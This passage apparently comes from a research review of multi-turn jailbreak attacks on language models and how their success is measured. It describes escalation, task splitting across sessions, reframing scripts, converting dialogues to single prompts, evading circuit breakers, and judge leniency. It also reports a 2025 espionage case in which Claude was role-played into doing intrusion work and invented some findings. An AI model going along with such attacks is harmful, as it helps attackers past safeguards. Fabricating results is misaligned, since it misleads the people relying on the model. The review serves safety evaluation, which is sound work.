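Here Δ is the target's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are from that ideal. As models improve, Δ shrinks and R must approach R*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful answer, a better model will tend to reveal them. The theorem does not imply that risk always rises with size, and for long answers the bound is probably too loose to be useful. For example, five 200-token answers with an excess loss of only 0.01 per token give a bound of 2.2, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

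Harmless answers can also help an attacker as training data. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. This closed about 39% of the gap between the two models' performance on harmful tasks, though training on harmful data worked better.

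All these experiments use a weak model in place of an unskilled person, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a fuller test, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five practical tasks, some using language models and others only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measures the effect of largely unrestricted help. Help obtained through split questions would probably be less useful.

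### The espionage campaign of 2025 and later cases

In the best-documented real case, an AI agent carried out the separate tasks itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, gave them to separate instances of Claude and collected the results across sessions.

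Besides splitting the task, the operators claimed to work for real security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so it is impossible to tell how much the splitting contributed. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation, and it banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

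These operators were well resourced, so the case mostly shows gains in speed and scale for people who already had skills. Later reports suggest that less skilled attackers benefit too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. But they weaken the objection about skill, because an agent that runs tools as well as answering questions can carry out the hard part of the task itself.

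Researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful agent tasks, split into six subtasks on average. To check that each subtask looked harmless, the researchers showed it to three safety classifiers without the overall task or the neighbouring steps.

Criminals have found the method independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* summarises an August 2026 study in which security researchers at Cisco Talos recovered prompt logs from attackers' own computers. The attackers had spread malicious projects over several sessions and files while using coding assistants from several companies. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or evasion techniques in the logs, but the safeguards still achieved little.

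## Experiments on why escalation gets past safety training

Splitting a task across conversations works because no single question warrants refusal. Escalation is harder to explain, since the final reply usually contains material that the target would refuse to write if asked outright. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red-teamers attack four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B over multiple turns in an ordinary chat window. The red-teamers achieved over 70% of HarmBench objectives, while automated single-prompt attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defences.

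Each red-teamer had 30 minutes per objective and could not edit the model's replies. If the first red-teamer only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer made another attempt. GPT-4o then applied a final filter. The 537 successful dialogues, which contain 2,912 messages, make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset.

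For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-prompt attacks on the same 240 objectives and counted an objective as achieved if any of the six succeeded. Human red-teamers still had success rates 20 to 65 percentage points higher on the three defences with public weights. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was available only through an API. The red-teamers achieved 70.4% of objectives on it, whereas its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, though under different conditions.

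This comparison changes both the number of turns and who writes the messages. Of the red-teamers' successes, 91.6% took more than one turn, but they could use as many turns as they liked, and nobody tested how well they would have done with one message. Some of their dialogues also relied on tricks unrelated to escalation, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated success rates. In later work, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in about half of runs against one of the same four defences, which shows that human attackers aren't essential.

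### Four possible explanations

A dialogue differs from a single prompt in several ways, any of which might weaken a model's refusals:

- Order: small steps from harmless to harmful make each request look like a reasonable continuation. If this is the cause, the same messages in a different order should work less well.
- Length: a long conversation may dilute safety training whatever it contains. In that case, harmless padding should help as much as escalation.
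- Feedback: the attacker learns from refusals and partial answers. An attacker who can't see the replies should then do much worse.
- Attempts: more messages simply mean more chances. Repetition should then close most of the gap.

Researchers have tested all four, although few of the experiments change only one factor at a time.

### Order against length

The most direct tests come from the survey by Li and colleagues. In the first test, they gave four target models the 100 JailbreakBench requests in three ways. The attacker asked directly, repeated the request with minor rewording up to ten times after refusals, or used Foot-in-the-Door with a limit of ten turns.

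| Target | Direct request | Repeated request | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six points, so extra attempts within a conversation explain little of the gap. Fresh conversations may be different, because the target's earlier refusals are no longer in its context. The result is weaker evidence about length, because the repeated requests filled the dialogue with refusals, which are usually short. Even with the same number of turns, the two conversations probably contained very different amounts of text. Foot-in-the-Door also repairs refusals and evasive answers, so its lead can't be attributed to escalating the requests alone.

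The second test controls better for conversation length. It uses the MRCJ attack, which asks preliminary questions before making the harmful request. Each question is labeled with its level of malice. The researchers kept the number of turns fixed and ordered the questions in three ways: rising in malice, staying at a low level, or at random. They took the 50 final requests from AdvBench.

| Target | Rising | Flat and mild | Random |
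|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |

The rising order beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. On Qwen2, all three orders were within six points of one another. The rising order tied with the flat order on both Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral, which contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that it did best on every model.

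Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since each request is worth two points and the researchers sampled the questions at random. In a further experiment, they ran an evenly rising schedule on the same models, which reached 96% on ChatGLM, against 74% in the table, and 68% on Llama-3, against 82%. These look like two runs of the same schedule, but they differ by 22 and 14 points, so the 8-point lead over the flat order on ChatGLM is hard to interpret.

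On Vicuna, mild questions alone worked as well as steady escalation, but a random order ruined the attack. This may be because a random order can put an openly harmful question near the start, provoking a refusal that stays in the conversation history. That would fit Xiong and colleagues' finding that very harmful insertions spoil an attack dialogue. Against weakly defended models, an attacker may only need to avoid provoking an early refusal, without careful escalation.

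The further experiment also varied how malice rose over four steps, always ending at the same level. Equal steps worked best on average, with 90% of requests succeeding at the last step. A schedule that paused at the second step and made its largest jump at the end reached 96% on Llama-3 but 28% on Qwen2. Swapping the sizes of that schedule's last two steps cut its success rate on Llama-3 to 20%. Such a large effect from a small change suggests that the particular questions mattered a good deal, as well as the schedule.

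GPT-4o judged every reply in these tests with JailbreakBench's prompt. It may have counted too many replies as successful jailbreaks, because Llama-3 usually refuses direct harmful requests but was scored as fulfilling a third of them here. That would inflate all the rates, but it is less likely to explain the gaps between conditions, which all had the same judge.

### How much of the dialogue the attack still needs

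If length itself weakened safety training, cutting a successful dialogue short should make it fail. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by replaying attacks without their early messages. They take a finished dialogue with attacker messages q_1 to q_j, where the last reply received a score v_j from the judge. Then they open a new conversation and send only the last k messages, word for word. The target writes new replies, and the judge gives the final one a score v′_(j,k). The effective horizon is the smallest k that recovers the original score:

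H = min { k : v′_(j,k) ≥ v_j − ε }

Here ε is the drop in score that the researchers tolerate, and H/j is the share of the messages that the attack still needs.

One example is a five-turn dialogue from X-Teaming that leads from a neutral question about inequality to mocking remarks about poorer people. The original replies scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The last message scored 4 when sent alone, one point short of the original 5. The last two messages together scored 5 again, so the effective horizon is 2 turns, a 0.4 share of the dialogue.

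Wei and colleagues measured what share of the messages in a successful attack were needed for it to succeed. They used dialogues of up to five turns from X-Teaming, with Llama-3.3-70B as the target, and from TROJail, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. In dialogues of three or more turns, 50% to 60% of the messages were enough on average. In a larger run with 1,500 harmful requests, 111 X-Teaming attacks succeeded at the fifth turn, and they needed 51% of their messages. In two-turn dialogues, the average was 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail, which implies that the last message was enough by itself in 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn successes and 64% of TROJail's.

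These figures probably understate how much context an attack needs. The measured horizon is the shortest length that works in any replay, so a single lucky reply can shorten it. If no replay recovers the score, even with every message included, the horizon is undefined, and the averages presumably leave those dialogues out. But He and colleagues got a similar result with a different test, in which deleting one earlier exchange made no difference to a successful attack about half the time.

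Even when the horizon is short, the early turns may have helped the attacker by showing it how the target reacts or leading it to the wording that finally worked. The replay test starts from messages that someone has already found, so it can't show whether an attacker could have found them in fewer turns.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the unneeded history does harm. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker against six targets for five turns on 159 HarmBench objectives, then gave each failed attack five more turns from one of three starting points. The table shows how many percentage points the extra turns added to the share of objectives achieved, averaged over the targets.

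| What stays in the history | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failed dialogue | +8.8 | +14.2 |
| Everything up to the best-scoring reply | +10.5 | +14.2 |
| Only the messages needed to recover the best score | +17.4 | +19.2 |

The shortest history gave the largest gain for every combination of attack and target. On GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, X-Teaming rose from 13.8% to 33.9% with the shortest history and to 22.0% with the whole dialogue. Finding the short history takes extra messages to the target, but these don't seem to explain X-Teaming's gain, since it averaged 16.3 messages per objective with the short history and 17.1 with the whole dialogue. ActorBreaker used more messages with the short history, 8.6 against 6.1, so part of its gain may come from the additional attempts.

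These results are evidence against the idea that a long conversation gradually weakens a model's resistance. At least in dialogues of this length, old messages often hindered the attack, perhaps because they included refusals and cautious answers that the target's later replies tended to match. The experiments did not test conversations of hundreds of turns, where the results might differ.

The horizon also helped with training attackers. TROJail gives every message equal credit for the final outcome. Wei and colleagues multiplied that credit by a factor β for messages before the effective horizon and left the rest of the training unchanged. With β = 0, early messages got no credit for the outcome, and the attack improved in five of nine combinations of target and benchmark but got worse in the other four. A value between 0.1 and 0.3, chosen on HarmBench for each target, improved all nine,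 by 6.9 points on average. This supports the view that early messages help the attacker search even when the finished attack can do without them.

But the gain depends heavily on β. On HarmBench, the attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.8% with TROJail's original credit, 95.3% with β = 0.1 and 77.5% with β = 0.3. Against Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.3 did better than β = 0.1, so whoever trains an attacker would have to tune β for each target.

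### Feedback without a conversation

An attacker can also learn from replies that are no longer in the target's context. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the attacker keeps a record of all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each message in a new session. The attacker therefore cannot escalate gradually within the target's own history, and any improvement must come from feedback or from the number of attempts.

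Each of the 21 scenarios gives the target a job, such as sorting support tickets or deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The attacker controls one piece of text that the target reads, and an automatic check decides whether the output breaks a rule. In one scenario, the attacker writes the author's response to reviewers and tries to get a paper with low scores accepted. Many of the scenarios are prompt injections, so the results are more relevant to how feedback helps attackers in general than to refusals of harmful requests.

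Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both attacker and target, in a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% on Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9% on Opus, 9.5% on GPT-5.4 and 16.8% on Gemini, and still rising. Their ICML abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same number of contests, so they probably revised the scoring. The count depends on the scoring method, and a broader check that also searches quotations and refusals for forbidden text finds 152 successes instead of 108.

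An attacker with 15 rounds gets both feedback and repeated chances, so Jain and colleagues separated the effects of the two on three of the scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that could see neither won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts. The sample is small, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.

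In another experiment, the target could remember earlier attempts, while the attacker's instructions stayed the same. The attacker won 17 of 54 contests, down from 31 without the memory. Nearly all of the drop came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from meeting notes and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. The attacker's wins fell from 13 to 11 in a scenario about another user's password and stayed at 5 in one about conference papers. A target that remembers earlier attempts can sometimes recognise a repeated trick, but the effect depends on the task.

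Jain and colleagues also replayed the messages from 62 winning contests without further adaptation. The messages succeeded in 67% of trials against the same target and in 12% against the other two, so they were mostly specific to one model. As in the effective-horizon experiments, much of the interaction served to find messages that worked again when replayed.

Feedback also raises success when the target keeps its history. Li and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming with the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. One followed a single fixed plan, another chose among several plans using the judge's scores, and the third had a language model read the whole dialogue and choose.

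| Target | Fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice by a model that reads the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The versions with feedback also had more plans to choose from, so feedback alone contributed at most the 20 to 28 points between the first and last columns. The fixed plans still achieved over half of the objectives on two of the targets. Together with SEMA's results, this suggests that an attacker needs feedback at some stage to discover what works on a model, but not necessarily during the attack.

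### Dialogues rewritten as single prompts

Multi-turn attacks might work because the alternation of messages and replies confuses a model that learned to refuse single requests. If so, an attack should weaken when its turns are removed. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the human dialogues in MHJ. Its method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), puts only the attacker's messages into one prompt, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short computer program. It does this with fixed templates and no language model to rewrite the messages. The target answers everything in one reply.

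Prompts converted from multi-turn jailbreak dialogues were tested on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. The converted prompts succeeded on 70.6% to 95.9% of the dialogues, depending on the target, and beat the original multi-turn versions by up to 17.5 percentage points. They used less than half as many tokens on average and were more likely to get past Llama Guard 3.

The comparison favours the single prompts in some respects. The red-teamers had written their messages for other targets and adapted them to those targets' replies, so the multi-turn baseline was a fixed script with no human attacker adapting it to the new target. The researchers also scored each dialogue by the best of its three converted versions, which gave the single prompt three chances. And they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, the threshold that agreed best with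 two human experts. M2S therefore shows that separate turns aren't essential once the messages exist, but not that one prompt beats a live attacker.

M2S also keeps the messages in their original order. The target has to answer the questions in sequence, so it has already answered the milder ones by the time it reaches the last. Escalation can therefore still happen within a single reply. Shuffling the list would show how much of M2S's success depends on the order.

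MHJ contains only successful attacks, so its messages are probably unusually easy to reuse. The same caveat applies to the effective-horizon results for successful dialogues, but less to the results for continuing failed attacks, where the shorter history also helped.

### Circuit breakers and the model's activations

The remaining evidence comes from inside the model. Circuit breakers, one of the four defences that the MHJ red-teamers attacked, act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. At any one layer of Llama-3-8B, each token has 4,096 of them. Zou and colleagues published the method in 2024. Training works as follows:

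1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy.
2. Both copies process examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. Training changes the second copy so that its activations for these answers no longer point in the same direction as the frozen copy's.
3. Both copies also process harmless examples, and training penalises the second copy for any change in its activations there.

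The loss for the harmful examples is

L = max(0, cos(R, R_cb))

where R is the frozen model's activation and R_cb the fine-tuned model's. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the start of training the copies are identical and the loss is 1. It reaches 0 once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. When such a model starts writing something harmful, its activations leave the path that would let it continue, and it may break down into repeated nonsense words.

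Since the defence responds to how the model represents its own output, it shouldn't matter how the attacker phrased the request. This held up well for single prompts. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that circuit breakers took only ten points off Crescendo's success rate, and most of that fall came from two of the ten objectives. For a petrol-bomb manual the rate dropped from 55.6% to 7.1%, while for several others it hardly moved, and on one it rose. (A rate of 7.1% is impossible with the planned 20 runs per objective, so the researchers must have left some runs out.)

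They then looked for the reason in their five handmade dialogues, using the classifier that labels each token's activations as harmful or benign. They had trained it on single exchanges, and it was over 99% accurate on unseen ones. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it, from only the last attacker message to the whole dialogue.

When the last message was the only context, the classifier marked many of the reply's tokens as harmful in most dialogues. That share usually fell sharply when the researchers added one earlier exchange, and tended to fall further as they added more. With the full dialogue as context, the reply's activations were closer to those of harmless text. The share rose again when they replaced the conversation with the direct request. The model's activations for the same reply thus resemble those of harmful or harmless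 text depending on what came before.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because no message contains an explicitly harmful request, so the model's activations stay in the region it associates with harmless text and trigger neither the refusal training nor the circuit breaker. On this account, by the last turn the model has all the context it needs to write the forbidden answer but still represents it as harmless. The sharp change after one added exchange also fits the short effective horizons, though the two studies used different attacks and measured different things.

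The main weakness of the study is that all five dialogues were successful attacks. If the share of harmful tokens also falls in failed attacks, that drop can't be what makes the others succeed. The study also didn't control for conversation length. The classifier learned only from single exchanges, so it might label a reply benign just because a conversation precedes it. One could test this by putting the same harmful reply after a harmless conversation of equal length and checking whether the activations shift as far.

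## MT-JailBench: how success is measured

Several attacks described so far did much worse when another group ran them, as X-Teaming did in the Mastermind comparison. A single-prompt attack is fairly easy to measure, since a researcher can send the same prompt to any model and judge one reply. In a dialogue, each message may depend on the target's last reply, so two runs of the same attack soon diverge and researchers have no fixed test to repeat. The target may also give only part of the answer, or spread it over several replies. The attacker decides when to stop, usually when its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge ends the conversation early and raises the score.

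Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench (May 2026) to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from such choices. They split Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), ActorBreaker and X-Teaming into five interchangeable modules: the judge, the strategy, prompt generation (writing the messages), prompt refinement (rewording those that failed) and flow control (choosing whether to advance, retry, restart or stop). A researcher can replace one module and keep the rest fixed. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attacker's messages throughout, GPT-4o was the judge, and the objectives were the standard 159 HarmBench behaviours.

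### Equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack in two settings, both with at most five turns. In the abundant setting, each attack kept roughly the resources of its original design, with up to 50 messages to the target. In the limited setting, every attack had ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table shows the share of objectives achieved on GPT-4o, first according to each attack's own judge and then when three judges had to agree.

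| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half with the smaller budget because it could no longer restart with a different actor. X-Teaming, which had ten plans in the abundant setting and one in the limited setting, lost 16 points on GPT-4o and 31 on Llama-3-8B. FITD lost at most eight points on any of the four targets.

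Crescendo gained five points on GPT-4o. Having fewer chances is unlikely to help an attack, so this is probably random variation, and differences of about five points between other attacks may mean equally little. The setup also partly explains Crescendo's stability. Its inventors gave it ten independent runs per task, but the abundant setting gave it extra retries and, as far as the listed configuration shows, no restarts. If it had started with ten runs, reducing its chances would probably have lowered its score more.

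### Three judges

The three judges are different prompts for GPT-4o. One, which X-Teaming and ActorBreaker use in similar form, grades replies from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policies. The other two come from Chain of Attack and FITD and give a yes or no. When all three had to agree that an attack succeeded, FITD's success rate fell by 59 to 69 points on every target, including a drop from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's fell by only five to nine points.

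FITD's own judge was unusually lenient toward FITD. Chain of Attack's judge was about as lenient on most other attacks but passed less than half as many of FITD's replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack may fit that attack too closely. Early stopping may also contribute to the gap, because FITD sends increasingly harmful requests only until its judge reports a success, and the other judges then grade that last reply. With a stricter judge, FITD might have continued to a more harmful answer, so 17.6% probably underestimates what it can do.

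Because all three judges must agree, one judge's mistaken rejection is enough to make a successful attack count as a failure. The judges are also three prompts to the same model, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

With budget and judges controlled, Crescendo rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o, while Chain of Attack dropped from first to third. Crescendo also led on both Llama-3 models, though by only four points on the larger one. X-Teaming led on GPT-5, with 25.2% against 18.3%. Much of the apparent progress since Crescendo therefore came from larger budgets and more lenient judges, at least among these five attacks.

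### Which module matters most

To find out what drives the remaining differences, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced its modules one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 messages. Prompt generation had the largest effect, and replacing Crescendo's generator with any of the others cut the success rate substantially. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The highest rates came from the generators of Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that don't plan their messages in advance.

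This result favours live generation, but the test put planned attacks at some disadvantage. To make the modules compatible, the researchers dropped FITD's Re-Align step, replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with retries and gave ActorBreaker a single actor. SEMA's results suggest that trained planners may also do better than these prompted ones. The experiment used one target, and because it kept the best module at each stage, it could have missed modules that work well only in combination.

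X-Teaming's many plans mattered less than its design implies. Zhang and colleagues compared its generator, which followed a new plan in each run, with Crescendo's, which kept one strategy but chose its words more randomly. Over up to 15 runs per objective, Crescendo's success rose faster at first, but the two ended at similar levels. X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more between runs, but this difference almost disappeared over whole dialogues. Conversations that start from different plans seem to become much the same by the time they reach the harmful request.

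They then combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The result, CrescendoX, beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets, with five turns, 20 messages and no restarts. The exceptions were two Claude models, on which Crescendo did slightly better. The researchers had chosen the modules using GPT-4o, so the other targets are a reasonable test of whether the choice generalises. But only the 5-point judge scored these runs, and some leads are tiny. On Gemini 3 Pro, CrescendoX beat Crescendo by a single objective.

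### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A restart gives an attacker another chance, and a simple formula shows how much that can matter. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the 2024 tests by Russinovich and colleagues, Crescendo had ten runs at each of 50 tasks, and 56.2% of its runs against GPT-4 succeeded. With p = 0.562 and k = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.438^10, or 99.97%. Crescendo actually achieved 98% of the tasks, which is 49 out of 50. The same calculation is much further off for the other attacks that had ten runs:

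| Attack on GPT-4 | Average success per run | Predicted share of tasks achieved in ten runs | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 99.97% | 98% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 99.4% | 76% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 99.0% | 86% |
| CIA | 35.6% | 98.8% | 82% |

The prediction is too high because it assumes that p is the same for every task, while the 56.2% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. On one task, every automated attack in the comparison failed, so p was close to zero and ten tries were not much better than one. Extra successes on an easy task can't make up for this, since each task counts only once. PAIR never succeeded on 24% of the tasks, so its average of 40% implies a rate of about 53% on the rest.

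A better model lets each objective have its own success probability. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these probabilities as draws from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A researcher estimates the parameters from a few attempts at each objective and then predicts the rate for a larger number, N. In this model, the predicted share of objectives with at least one success is:

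ASR@N = 1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × ... × [(β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)]

With α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, for example, the average success rate per attempt is 40%, but most objectives are either very easy or very hard. Ten attempts then give a 74% success rate, close to PAIR's actual 76%. These parameters weren't fitted to PAIR's results, but they show how much variation in difficulty can lower the overall success rate.

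Extra attempts can therefore raise the success rate by very different amounts on two tests with the same average rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The average success rate of a single attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out much more as the temperature rose. At a low temperature, a model presumably gives nearly the same reply each time, so a prompt works almost always or almost never and repetition adds little.

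Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success, a problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises for attacks that generate many candidates. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed replies as successful jailbreaks and its errors are independent. An attacker that never succeeds would still be credited with at least one success 18% of the time if the judge read ten replies, and 64% of the time if it read fifty.

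### Partial and indirect answers

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses a checklist because a single score doesn't show whether anyone could act on a reply. Its attack has five phases, in which it asks what the target can do, provokes a refusal, points out that the refusal contradicts the target's earlier answer, presents the request as a legitimate task, and asks for the complete answer. A run lasts at most 15 turns.

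Three small models from different developers act as grader, critic and defender, debate each reply for two rounds and vote on each item. For the final phase, three items are critical:

- The answer is complete and structured.
- It contains real values, not placeholders.
- It gives specific steps or quantities that a person could follow.

A reply that meets any one of these counts towards the lenient success rate, and a reply that meets all three counts towards the full rate.

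Shen and colleagues tested seven harmful goals on six models, making 42 attacks in each of three runs with identical settings. The lenient rate was between 97.6% and 100%, while the full rate was 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%. Up to a third of the attacks therefore met the lenient rule without producing a complete, usable answer. The 12-point range in the full rate came from chance alone, since the settings did not change.

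The checklist makes the criterion explicit, but the people who tested it labelled only 34 replies. The jury wrongly flagged five of the 14 they considered harmless. It also scored every turn during the attack, so the attacker was optimising against the jury that graded it. Shen and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on what an attacker without those scores could achieve.

Stopping the attack after the refusal or contradiction phase cut the lenient rate to 29% and 36%, respectively, while continuing through the reframing phase restored it to 97.6%. This doesn't show that long conversations are more dangerous in general, because the shorter versions ended before the script normally asks for the answer.

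Some replies refuse the request and still reveal harmful information. Wang, Sycara and Xie call this para-jailbreaking in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*. They connect it with "safe completion", the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which rewards the most helpful answer the safety policy allows instead of a flat refusal. Their attacker keeps up an innocent cover story, and a separate judge reads the replies after the session ends. The judge scores the direct answer separately from any alternatives the target offered.

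On 100 AdvBench tasks, the attack succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5, but only 12% of the attacks produced a harmful direct answer. Another 51% succeeded through the alternatives alone. On GPT-4o, all the successes were direct. A judge that looks for refusals, or checks only whether the reply answered the request, would probably miss most of the successes on GPT-5. But the wider definition is harder to apply, because information related to a harmful goal is not always harmful itself.

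### How far judges agree with people

Comparisons with human labels have found that automated judges make large errors in both directions, counting failed attacks as successes and missing real ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 replies from the validation set of HarmBench's classifier, a model trained to detect successful attacks. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that people agreed with 83.5% of the successes it flagged, and a recall of 0.974, meaning that it caught 97.4% of the successes people had identified. Three general-purpose language models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

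If an attack really succeeded half the time and these error rates stayed the same, the classifier would give a success rate of about 58%. The language model with the highest recall would give between 35% and 40%, and the one with the lowest would give 3% or 4%. Gao recommends that researchers publish their judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample and correct the success rate for the judge's precision.

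The sample should come from the target being tested, because a judge that works well on one model can fail on another. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges with people on replies from five models. The GPT-based judge agreed with people on 88.6% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but only 13.4% of replies from a small DeepSeek-R1 model, where it missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of the DeepSeek replies but flagged 60% of the harmless ones as harmful.

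The choice of judge can decide whether a model looks safe. When Song and colleagues ran CoSafe, an older set of harmful dialogues, against GPT-5, Llama Guard classified 0.6% as successful and GPT-4o mini classified 51.9% as successful. Two newer judges also differed by about 30 percentage points on two of the five main targets.

### Fixed dialogues and live attackers

Russinovich and colleagues argued in 2024 that multi-turn test sets are hard to build because each message depends on a particular model's reply. They proposed using their automated attack as the test instead. Song and colleagues' MultiBreak, by contrast, contains 10,389 dialogues with two to six attacker messages written in advance, covering 2,665 distinct harmful intents.

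The researchers built the set of dialogues by fine-tuning small open-weight models to write them and testing the results on four other open-weight models. They kept a dialogue if it succeeded in at least 75% of target-judge combinations. Another model rewrote promising dialogues that gave inconsistent results, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then retrained the dialogue-writing models on the successful dialogues and repeated the process.

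In a comparison on GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt per intent and Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's dialogues succeeded 71.0% of the time, X-Teaming 49.9% and ActorAttack (ActorBreaker's earlier name) 38.0%. But the budgets were equal only during testing. MultiBreak's dialogues had already been through a search that removed failures, with Llama Guard as one of the judges, while the one-attempt limit kept X-Teaming from trying another plan. The result shows that selected scripts can transfer well to a new model, but it doesn't show that writing messages in advance is better than writing each one after reading the replies.

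When the target refuses, a fixed script can also continue as if it had answered. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate how naturally the dialogues flowed. MultiBreak scored higher than ActorAttack with GPT-4.1 mini as the target (0.95 against 0.88), but lower with Llama-3.1-8B (0.71 against 0.76). The Llama model tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, which probably explains part of the difference.

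Fixed dialogues give every model the same questions, cost little to run and let other researchers repeat the test, but they can become outdated. On GPT-5, four older sets, including CoSafe, scored between 0.6% and 8.7% under Llama Guard. Song and colleagues used their method to write 880 new dialogues against gpt-oss-20b, and this set scored 32.4% on GPT-5 with the same judge. A developer who relied only on the older sets and that judge would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's resistance.

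Live attackers can adjust to a new target, so they are more like a determined attacker, but their scores also depend on the attacker model, the budget and chance. A developer can use fixed dialogues to check whether a change to a model has made it worse, and live attackers to look for weaknesses that the dialogues miss. A high success rate on either is evidence of a weakness if the judge is reliable, but a low rate on fixed dialogues is weaker evidence of safety.

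### When two success rates are comparable

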